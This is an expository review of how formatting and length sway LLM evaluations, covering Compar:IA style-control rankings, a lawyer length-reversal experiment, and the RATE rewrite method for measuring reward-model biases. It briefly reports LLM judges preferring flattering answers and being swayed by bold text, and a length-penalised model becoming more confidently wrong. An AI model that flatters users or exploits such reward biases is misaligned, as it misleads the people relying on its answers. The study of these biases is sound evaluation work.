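*What Wins a Vote?*, published in September 2026, compares raw and adjusted rankings with outside indicators. Its data come from Compar:IA, a voting site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The researchers, one of whom works for the site, analyzed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, and ranked 116 models. They measured only the text a user had seen when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

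They began with a Bradley–Terry regression on five formatting features, then added length and seven measures of language, such as readability and sentence length. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
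| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. On those same votes, the estimate for bold was +20.4% when only formatting was included and +11.0% when all the features were. For two equally strong models, these estimates correspond to winning 54.6% and 52.6% of votes. Almost half of the apparent effect of bold was therefore shared with length and language.

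Length itself added 8.3% to the odds. The largest positive estimate, +16.8%, was for vocabulary variety, the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. This measure is nearly unrelated to length, but it may rise when an answer uses more specific terms, so it may partly measure substance.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. But adding length and language to the formatting features only raised the share of votes the regression classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%. Ranks can therefore change a lot even when the regression explains the votes only slightly better.

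The effect of bold also depended on how many questions the user had asked. With all the features included, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% after several. The effects of length (10.9% and 7.7%) and vocabulary variety (16.2% and 13.7%) changed much less, and those changes were not statistically significant.

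The researchers suggest that bold text and headers help voters find the main points, and that this matters less once voters have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have received better first answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a longer conversation makes people discount formatting.

### Three checks that fit both explanations

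The researchers tried to find out whether formatting was swaying voters or accompanying better answers. They ran three descriptive checks:

- **Do preferred models format more?** A model's average formatting had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating, and 0.46 with its rating after style control. Formatting could be winning votes, or stronger models could be producing better-organized answers.
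- **Does formatting matter equally among strong and weak models?** One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 20.3% among the lowest-rated models, 12.2% in the middle group and 13.5% among the highest-rated. Bold text may compensate for weak content, but the researchers had formed these groups from the same votes.
- **Do heavy formatters fall furthest?** They do, but the correlation of −0.98 only confirms that the regression deducts points for formatting, as intended.

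They also looked at the 5.3% of votes in which the raw and adjusted ratings predicted different winners. The winning answer had more formatting in 51.6% of these votes and the losing answer in 40.9%, which again fits both explanations.

### Comparing the rankings with outside tests

Compar:IA's own leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on and off gave these ranks:

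| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Picking out the changes that match one's expectations does not test whether the adjusted ranking is better. The adjustment makes the ranking more plausible to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium, but it also pushed Gemini 3.1 Pro further below Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher (155 against 140) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models.

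For a more systematic check, the researchers compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven capability benchmarks, which score models on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and programming. They matched only identical versions of models and required at least ten matches per benchmark. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated:

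| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Formatting control minus raw (95% interval) | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) | 0.358 |
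| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. The seven results are not independent, because the same models appear in several benchmarks and a few unusual models could tilt all seven. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for independent results, which would all agree in direction by chance once in 64 tries. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that changed most on the live leaderboard, are missing from the comparison with the Epoch index.

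The researchers then compared the same rankings with four that Arena published on 16 July 2026:

| Arena ranking | Models | Raw | Formatting control | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, raw | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Overall, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |
| French, raw | 40 | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.698 |
| French, style-controlled | 40 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.693 |

Here formatting control slightly raised every correlation, though again every interval for the difference includes zero. The gains were larger against Arena's style-controlled rankings (0.040 and 0.072) than against its raw ones (0.008 and 0.017). One would expect this if making similar deductions makes two sites' rankings more similar, whether or not the deductions are right. Adjusting for all the features lowered all four correlations, but only the drop against the raw overall ranking was statistically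 significant.

The researchers conclude that the adjustment changes what the ranking measures, but that there is no evidence it measures capability better. They advise sites to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and to state that controlling for length and formatting may also remove credit for completeness. Readers can then use the gap between the two ranks to see how much a model's position depends on measured presentation, though not to decide which rank to believe.

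### Which yardstick is fair

Capability benchmarks have the advantage that taste in formatting doesn't affect whether a model solved a math problem. But they don't measure most of what makes an explanation clear, so useful formatting doesn't improve a model's score. A model can answer a medical question correctly and still explain the answer in a way that few patients would understand.

Even a clear fall in correlation with these benchmarks wouldn't prove that style control had removed quality. Suppose newer models are better at mathematics and also use more bold text. If voters like bold text for its own sake, this bias lifts the newer models and brings the raw ranking closer to the mathematics ranking. Style control removes the bias, and the correlation falls. Similarly, if weaker models used more useful formatting, the correlation could rise because style control removed the credit they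 got for it.

Agreement with another preference ranking is a reasonable test when an LLM judge is a substitute for the voters behind that ranking. This was the case for AlpacaEval, whose length correction brought an LLM judge closer to Arena's human votes. Agreement is much less informative about whether people's own preferences are biased, since voters on two sites can share the same bias.

Resistance to gaming matters to a site whose ranking influences how developers train their models. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the slightly more rigorous of two correct answers to a math problem, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold formatting to it. A good adjustment should cancel gains from formatting. Resistance to gaming is not enough to make a ranking useful, though, since bold text wouldn't affect an alphabetical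 list of models either.

Expert ratings of the same answers that people voted on would provide a closer check. Elhassan and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry preference was negatively associated with clinicians' ratings on safety criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. An analyst could test whether style control weakens that association. The result would be direct evidence about medical safety, but not about whether the answers were pleasant or easy to read.

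The choice also depends on whose experience the ranking should describe. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji, even when accuracy is the same, and that users differ most in their taste for links, emoji and tables. A ranking based on average taste may therefore predict many users' choices poorly, whether or not it controls for style.

### Reversing which legal document is longer

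*JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length by changing the documents themselves. The main study covered 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a court order or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six attributes, including completeness and depth of analysis. Practicing lawyers then compared pairs of documents and chose the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time.

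The better document was almost always the longer one, so the lawyers could have been choosing by length. The size of the gap seemed to matter little. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (over 961 words). They may have favored the longer document largely regardless of how much longer it was.

In the follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one. The new version was supposed to be longer than the excellent document by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target was 3,000. They accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document.

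Twelve of the original lawyers then judged pairs they had already judged in their earlier form, for a total of 300 judgments. The table gives the share that favored the excellent document:

| Comparison | Judgments | Before | After | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
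| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To divide the original preference between length and everything else, the researchers used a simple model. Let *L* be the advantage from being the longer document and *Q* the advantage from all other differences. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of *L*:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share due to other differences runs from 6% to 57%.

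The researchers don't interpret the 66% as length bias, because the rewriting may have changed the documents' quality as well as their length. In the example, the new document is three times as long as the one it replaced, and the extra 2,000 words probably contain something of value.

A modest improvement in the weaker document from the rewriting would change the result considerably. If the improvement lowered *Q* by 10 percentage points, the same win rates would imply that *L* is only 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If the rewriting made the document worse, the share for length would be larger than 66%. The experiment shows that reversing length, together with whatever else changed with it, can reverse the lawyers' preference, but adjusting for style requires an estimate of the effect of length alone.

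### Experiments that change presentation

Arena doesn't appear to have published any of the randomized trials that Li and colleagues planned in 2024. Chen and colleagues extended Arena's regression instead when they studied tone and emoji. In 2026, *What Wins a Vote?* still recommended that voting sites run controlled experiments on presentation. Several smaller experiments by other researchers partly answer the question.

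*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with fixed content. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and then shorten the results, with instructions to change nothing else each time. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, while reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time. In a similar test of structure, such as lists, reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.

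The result for length suggests that people don't reward extra words for their own sake. If so, the positive length coefficients in regressions on human votes must come largely from something that usually accompanies length, such as more information, and an adjustment that subtracts the whole coefficient removes too much. By contrast, the result for structure suggests that people like organized text even when the content is nearly the same.

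There are reasons to be cautious about both results. About 90 pairs had a clear majority in the length test, so the 33.7% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The rewrites also changed more than length. In the paper's sample pair, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. The longer sentence is much harder to read, and readers may have disliked its heavy wording. In the structure test, participants were told to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made it matter more than it would in ordinary use.

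Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, did the reverse, keeping length similar and changing the amount of information. A language model expanded short descriptions of photographs in two ways, either by adding details from other people's descriptions of the same photograph or by saying the same thing in more words. Thirty participants chose which of the two longer versions they would want if they couldn't see the image, and they significantly preferred the one with more details. Unlike voters on a public site, they had been warned in the instructions that a long description may contain less information than a short one, so the experiment shows what people prefer when they are alert to padding.

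In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read pairs of answers or to hear a synthetic voice speak the same words, so no answer had to be rewritten. The 94 participants gave each answer about nine ratings in each form. The readers' and listeners' average ratings favored the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, close to chance. Some of this disagreement is random variation between small groups of raters.

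Longer answers received higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was stronger among readers (a coefficient of 4.9, against 3.5 among listeners). Both groups received the same words, so the gap can't come from a difference in the information provided. Part of the advantage of length therefore depends on whether people read or hear the answer, although listeners may also take in less of a long one. Switching from text to speech is a much larger change than adding bold text, and the experiment doesn't show how much formatting on a screen would affect ratings.

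Other experiments measured outcomes besides preference. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and asked people how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, which is better evidence of a harmful bias than a preference vote would be.

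Two studies of scientific writing suggest that people reward clearer wording. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers rated texts that a language model had improved as clearer than the originals, by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers different abstracts of the same papers. The readers rated human-written abstracts edited by a language model above both the originals and abstracts the model had written by itself. But the editing instructions required 150 to 200 words stating the objectives, results and conclusions, so the model could have changed the content as well as the wording.

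### A trial that would settle the matter

A voting site could test the effect of bold text by removing the bold formatting from one of the two answers in a random half of its votes, just before displaying it and without changing any words. The difference in win rate would be the effect of bold text on votes, and the site could compare it with the estimate from its regression.

Suppose the regression estimates that a typical amount of bold text raises the odds of winning by 11%, but the trial shows an increase of 4%. The difference comes from other qualities of answers that use bold text, and the regression has been deducting more than two and a half times as much as it should, measured in log-odds. The site could correct this by using the experimental value in its ratings. It could also test whether formatting matters less in long conversations by running the same trial on votes cast after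 one question and on votes cast after several.

If people compared a formatted answer directly with a plain copy and chose the formatted one 52.6% of the time, a trial would need about 2,900 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Removing bold text at random from ordinary battles would require several times as many, because the models' other differences add noise and the site has to compare two groups of votes. A large voting site could collect that many votes, but the experiments with a few hundred judgments are too small.

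Such a trial would establish how much bold text affects votes, but not whether the effect is a bias. To find that out, researchers would also have to vary the substance of the answers and measure how well people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers a design to follow. The study varied whether an answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources, in all eight combinations. It recorded whether participants agreed with the answer and whether their own final answers were correct.

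A trial of style could likewise test complete and incomplete answers, each in plain and formatted versions. If formatting wins votes and helps people find a warning or reach a correct decision, it is part of the answer's quality, and a ranking of quality should keep the credit for it. The case for removing that credit is much stronger if formatting wins votes without any such benefit. The clearest sign of bias would be people choosing an incomplete answer more often when it is the formatted one, and then making worse decisions.

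The main difficulty is keeping the content fixed, which is harder for some style features than others. A program can remove bold formatting without changing a word. Turning a list into a paragraph is harder because a list can leave out how its items are related, while a paragraph often needs a word such as "because" or "instead", which adds a claim.

Length is the hardest style feature to change without also changing the content. When Cahyono gave notes about the user to DeepSeek V4 Pro, its median answer shrank from 530 to 152 words. The share of critical information it included fell from 96% to 89%, and the share of optional information fell from 61% to 37%. The method of shortening also affects the content. Kapur and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's image descriptions were more specific when they asked it to be concise than when they limited it to 200 characters, even after accounting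 for length.

Lengthening has the opposite problem. One original description in Kapur and colleagues' data mentions a man eating a hot dog. When instructed to use more words but say the same thing, their model added that a hot dog is a cooked sausage in a sliced bun. Most readers would call this padding, but it is information for someone who has never heard of a hot dog. Whether two answers have the same content therefore depends partly on who reads them, so researchers testing the effect of length have to specify the readers before they can claim to have changed only the number of words.

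## Estimating a reward model's response to one attribute by rewriting answers

A reward model can score any text, so an analyst can find out in seconds how it responds to bold text by editing an answer and scoring it again. Doing the same with voters would take thousands of new votes, because a leaderboard has votes only on the answers that models happened to write. Each vote also depends on who cast it, while a reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer.

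The analyst still needs a second text that differs from the first in only one attribute. For attributes such as length, sentiment or helpfulness, this requires rewriting the answer, and Reber and colleagues use a language model to do it. They tell the model to change one target attribute, but language models also make many other, off-target changes, such as correcting spelling. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, instead of with the original.

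### Three estimators

Write *R(y)* for the reward model's score of answer *y*, leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short. Let *w* be 1 if the answer has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The naive estimator compares the average scores of the *n*₁ answers that have the attribute and the *n*₀ answers that lack it:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{w=1} R(y) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{w=0} R(y)$$

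As in the earlier example, where negative answers had more typos, the result includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with an edited version of itself. Write *Re(y, 0)* for a rewrite that removes the attribute and *Re(y, 1)* for one that adds it. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

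Rewriting an answer to change one attribute keeps the topic and most of the content the same. But a language model has rewritten only one of the two texts, so the difference in their reward scores also includes the effect of any changes it made to other attributes.

RATE replaces the original with a text that has the same value of the attribute but has also been through the language model:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{RATE}} = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

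The full procedure has six steps:

1. Label each answer as having or lacking the attribute. A classifier can do this if the dataset has no labels, and a measure such as length can be split into long and short.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer to the opposite value, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value, with the same kind of instructions.
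4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences separately for answers that originally had the attribute (the ATT) and answers that originally lacked it (the ATU).
6. Average the two results, weighted by the number of answers in each group, to get the ATE.

The instruction in steps 2 and 3 determines what the estimate means. Asking the language model to make an answer more helpful leaves helpfulness undefined, while asking it to add relevant information or clarification specifies a narrower treatment. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until they change the intended attribute. The method is cheap enough to repeat, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost them about $60.

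### The vowel example

Reber and colleagues illustrate the three estimators with an attribute that should have no effect, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that do, and left the other reviews alone. One altered review begins, "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". These are a reward model's scores for that review and for one without added typos:

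| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The three estimators give very different results:

| Estimator | First review | Second review | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | – | −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 |
| Single rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −1.0 |
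| RATE | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o's first rewrite of the misspelled review starts with "Great" instead of "It", but it also corrects the typos, despite the instruction to change nothing else. The single-rewrite estimator therefore compares a misspelled review with a clean one, and the 2.0-point drop caused by the typos looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite starts with "It" again and still has no typos, so RATE compares two clean reviews.

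GPT-4o made a different off-target change in the second review. It changed the opening words from "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both of the texts that RATE compares contain the "ex-", so its effect on the score cancels out.

The gap between the single-rewrite and RATE estimates depends on how much the score changes between the original and the rewrite of the rewrite. Let *g*₁ be the average change for answers that had the attribute, *g*₀ the average change for those that lacked it, and *p* the share that had it. The definitions then imply

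$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} - \hat\tau_{\text{RATE}} = (1 - p)\,g_0 - p\,g_1$$

Here *g*₁ is 2.0, *g*₀ is 0.1 and *p* is one half, so the gap is 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.95. If rewriting had improved both reviews equally, the two estimates of the ATE would have been equal, but the single-rewrite estimates of the ATT and ATU would still have been wrong, one too low and the other too high by the same amount.

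### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide an answer's properties into three groups. *W* is the target attribute, *Z* covers properties that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ covers properties that rewriting may change, such as spelling and word choice. They then make two assumptions:

- **Off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** The language model produces the same mix of spelling, wording and formatting whether it is adding the attribute or removing it.
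- **The effect of off-target changes on the score is additive.** The score is the sum of one part that depends on *W* and *Z* and another that depends on ξ.

With additivity, the score of an answer is

$$R = R_{WZ}(w, z) + R_{\xi}(\xi)$$

Take an answer that has the attribute. RATE compares two rewrites of it, one with the attribute and one without. Let *r* be the average value of *R*ξ for texts this language model has rewritten. The first assumption makes *r* the same for both rewrites, so the expected difference is

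$$[R_{WZ}(1, z) + r] - [R_{WZ}(0, z) + r] = R_{WZ}(1, z) - R_{WZ}(0, z)$$

The right-hand side is the true effect, because changing only *W* in the original would leave *R*ξ unchanged. The off-target changes can differ between the two rewrites of each answer, as long as their average effect on the score is the same.

From these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives unbiased estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE. The theorem also requires bounded scores, independently sampled answers, and a population in which some answers have the attribute and some lack it. The estimates are consistent, and their typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

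Both assumptions can fail. For example, if a reward model favors length only in well-written answers, RATE will find a preference for length among GPT-4o's polished rewrites that doesn't exist among clumsy originals. Language models may also be better at adding an attribute than at removing it. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a study that uses rewrites to explain reward models, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of ordinary rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one.

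### Tests where the effect should be known

To test the estimators, Reber and colleagues built datasets in which the target attribute is increasingly correlated with something else. A good estimator should give the same estimate on all of them, since changing which answers are in the dataset doesn't change the reward model.

The first test extends the vowel example. The researchers varied the percentage of misspelled words in reviews that started with a vowel, and scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an open reward model. As the percentage rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

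The second test used a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Like a reward model, the classifier takes a text and returns a number, but the number should depend on how positive the text is and hardly at all on its length. About 9,000 film reviews were sampled in different proportions, from a set in which half the positive and half the negative reviews were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. As the association between length and positivity grew, the naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the RATE estimate didn't drift.

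One would expect this drift if GPT-4o made each review's sentiment slightly clearer. In the balanced set, this would raise the scores of positive reviews and lower those of negative ones, and the errors would cancel. When all the long reviews are positive, their shortened versions score slightly higher than the originals, and when all the short reviews are negative, their lengthened versions score slightly lower. Both effects make length appear to reduce the score.

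An estimator that always returned zero would pass both tests. The third test is harder to pass this way because it used helpfulness, an attribute that a reward model should favor. Using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity, the researchers made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the single-rewrite and RATE estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE varied less. But the true effect of helpfulness on this reward model is unknown, so the test can't show whether RATE's estimate is the right size.

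### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to FsfairX and two other open reward models, ArmoRM and one from the Korean company NCSOFT. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the scores. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The difference for length was large enough that the researchers suggest the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

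Their appendix gives ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum. Half of the originals are long and half are short. The average scores are

| Answers | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

The naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.123 − 0.109 = 0.014. The single-rewrite estimate is the average of 0.009 and 0.029, or 0.019. The RATE estimate is the average of 0.000 and 0.004, or 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how the estimates can differ. Lengthening the short answers raised their average score by 0.029, and 0.025 of that increase remained after GPT-4o shortened them again.

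Some of the lasting gain probably came from better writing. One short answer began without a capital letter, "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", and GPT-4o turned this into a proper opening sentence about how the games' controls have evolved. GPT-4o may also have added facts when it lengthened an answer and kept them when it shortened the answer again. RATE excludes both kinds of gain from its estimate of the effect of length because both texts it compares have them.

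In the content-and-padding example, a naive comparison of long and short answers would give an effect of 0.6 per unit of length, while a rewrite that added only padding would give 0.2. The apparent length bias would be two thirds smaller, even though both analyses use the same reward model.

But the estimates could also shrink because the rewrites change length too little. Suppose the long answers in a dataset have 200 more words than the short ones on average, and GPT-4o adds only 50 words when told to make an answer longer. If each word has the same effect on the score, RATE's estimate will be a quarter of the naive one even if there was no confounding. A fair comparison of the two estimates must therefore account for the difference in length behind each.

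The three reward models are also closely related. The developers of both ArmoRM and the NCSOFT model started from FsfairX, so the finding might not apply to reward models with different training. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double-rewriting procedure on newer reward models trained on another dataset and still found a modest preference for length. But they counted how often the longer version scored higher, not by how much, so their results can't be compared directly with RATE's average effects.

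### A reward model built to reduce length bias

NCSOFT's reward model is a useful test case because its developers set out to reduce such biases. For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made 8,504 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. In some pairs, a strong language model answers a slightly different question from the one asked, while a weaker model answers the right one. In others, the worse answer contains a deliberate error, such as a false claim about where a bird lives. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and part of FsfairX's original data, then merged its weights with those of FsfairX.

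The test for length bias measured how often a reward model chose a correct answer over a longer incorrect one. FsfairX did so 41.2% of the time and the new model 82.4%. The test's 34 comparisons are 17 pairs in both orders, and order makes no difference to a reward model that scores each answer separately. The improvement is therefore from 7 correct choices out of 17 to 14.

According to Reber and colleagues, RATE estimates suggest that length bias fell less than it first appears. If most of FsfairX's apparent preference for length came from other qualities of long answers, there was little length bias to remove. The new model could still do much better on Park and colleagues' test, because a reward model can pass it by penalizing the error in the longer answer, without any change in how length itself affects the score. Park and colleagues suggest that learning to reject errors may explain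 some of the improvement.

Their other explanation is that the new model learned to reject qualities typical of GPT-4's writing, since GPT-4 wrote most of the worse answers. This could have side effects. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples to a bias "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and RATE's estimates suggest that the new model may have begun to penalize complexity. Someone who looked only at the naive estimates would have overestimated how much the new training helped with length and could have missed the possible penalty on complexity.

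Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) dealt with length differently in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained a reward model, ArmoRM, to predict ratings for 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset.

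Verbosity can affect the score even when the correlation is zero. Like style control in the content-and-padding example, such a correction can deduct too much for length, so that padding lowers the score. Rewrites that added only padding would reveal this penalty, whereas a naive comparison of long and short answers would show no difference and suggest that the correction had worked.

### A response is not necessarily a bias

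RATE estimates how a reward model responds to an attribute, but calling that response a bias requires a standard for how the model should respond, such as the preferences of people who read the same pairs of texts. By that standard, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a bias toward length but hardly any toward structure. For structure, the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs.

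For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of readers on more than half of the pairs. LLM judges preferred answers that flattered the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Structure had the largest effect, so a developer who looked only at effect size would have corrected it first, even though it was the attribute on which reward models and people agreed most.

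RATE's results also depend on the rewrites. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how an answer would read with one attribute changed, so the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgment. This limits which attributes the method can handle. Making a review negative is a fairly clear task, but GPT-4o also has to rewrite some texts that have no obvious opposite.

### From the reward model to the trained model

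Reber and colleagues also point out that RATE doesn't predict how a language model will behave after training on the reward. Training usually raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of writing answer *y* is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the model before training and β sets how strongly training holds it back. Suppose RATE finds that adding a list raises the score by 0.5, and that answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by *e* to the power of 0.5/β:

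| Lists before training | β | Lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.5% |

The same effect on the score can therefore change a model's style slightly or completely, depending on the training settings and how the model wrote before training.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a more general result about attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, and vary only the language model at the start of training. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves the answers but also shifts another irrelevant feature, such as how confident they sound. In the third, it causes such a shift without improving the answers. In the fourth, it makes the answers worse without causing such a shift. RATE would give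 the same estimates in all four cases because it measures only the reward model.

They also show such a shift in practice. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer had 170 tokens instead of 204, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without answer choices, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which would make answers sound more confident. An estimate of the effect of length on the penalized reward would have shown that the correction succeeded, but not that accuracy fell.

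Other tests of reward models have the same limitation. The usual test measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, predict well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several finished answers. The paper concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to be useful in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that some ranking errors harm training while others are harmless or helpful. It proposes accuracy measures that account for this, and these usually predicted the trained model's performance better than standard accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

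*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only answers written by the model being trained, which may differ a lot from those in a benchmark. RATE's estimates for film reviews and Reddit answers may likewise not apply to a chatbot's answers. An analyst can reduce this gap by applying RATE to answers from the model about to be trained and repeating the analysis as its writing changes.

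RATE can also help explain a result after training. If developers train a model to be concise and it still writes long answers, Reber and colleagues suggest using RATE to check whether the reward model is contributing to the problem. If lengthening the trained model's answers raises their scores, the reward model is a likely cause. If it doesn't, the developers should look at other parts of the training.

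## Checking that a rewrite changed only what was intended

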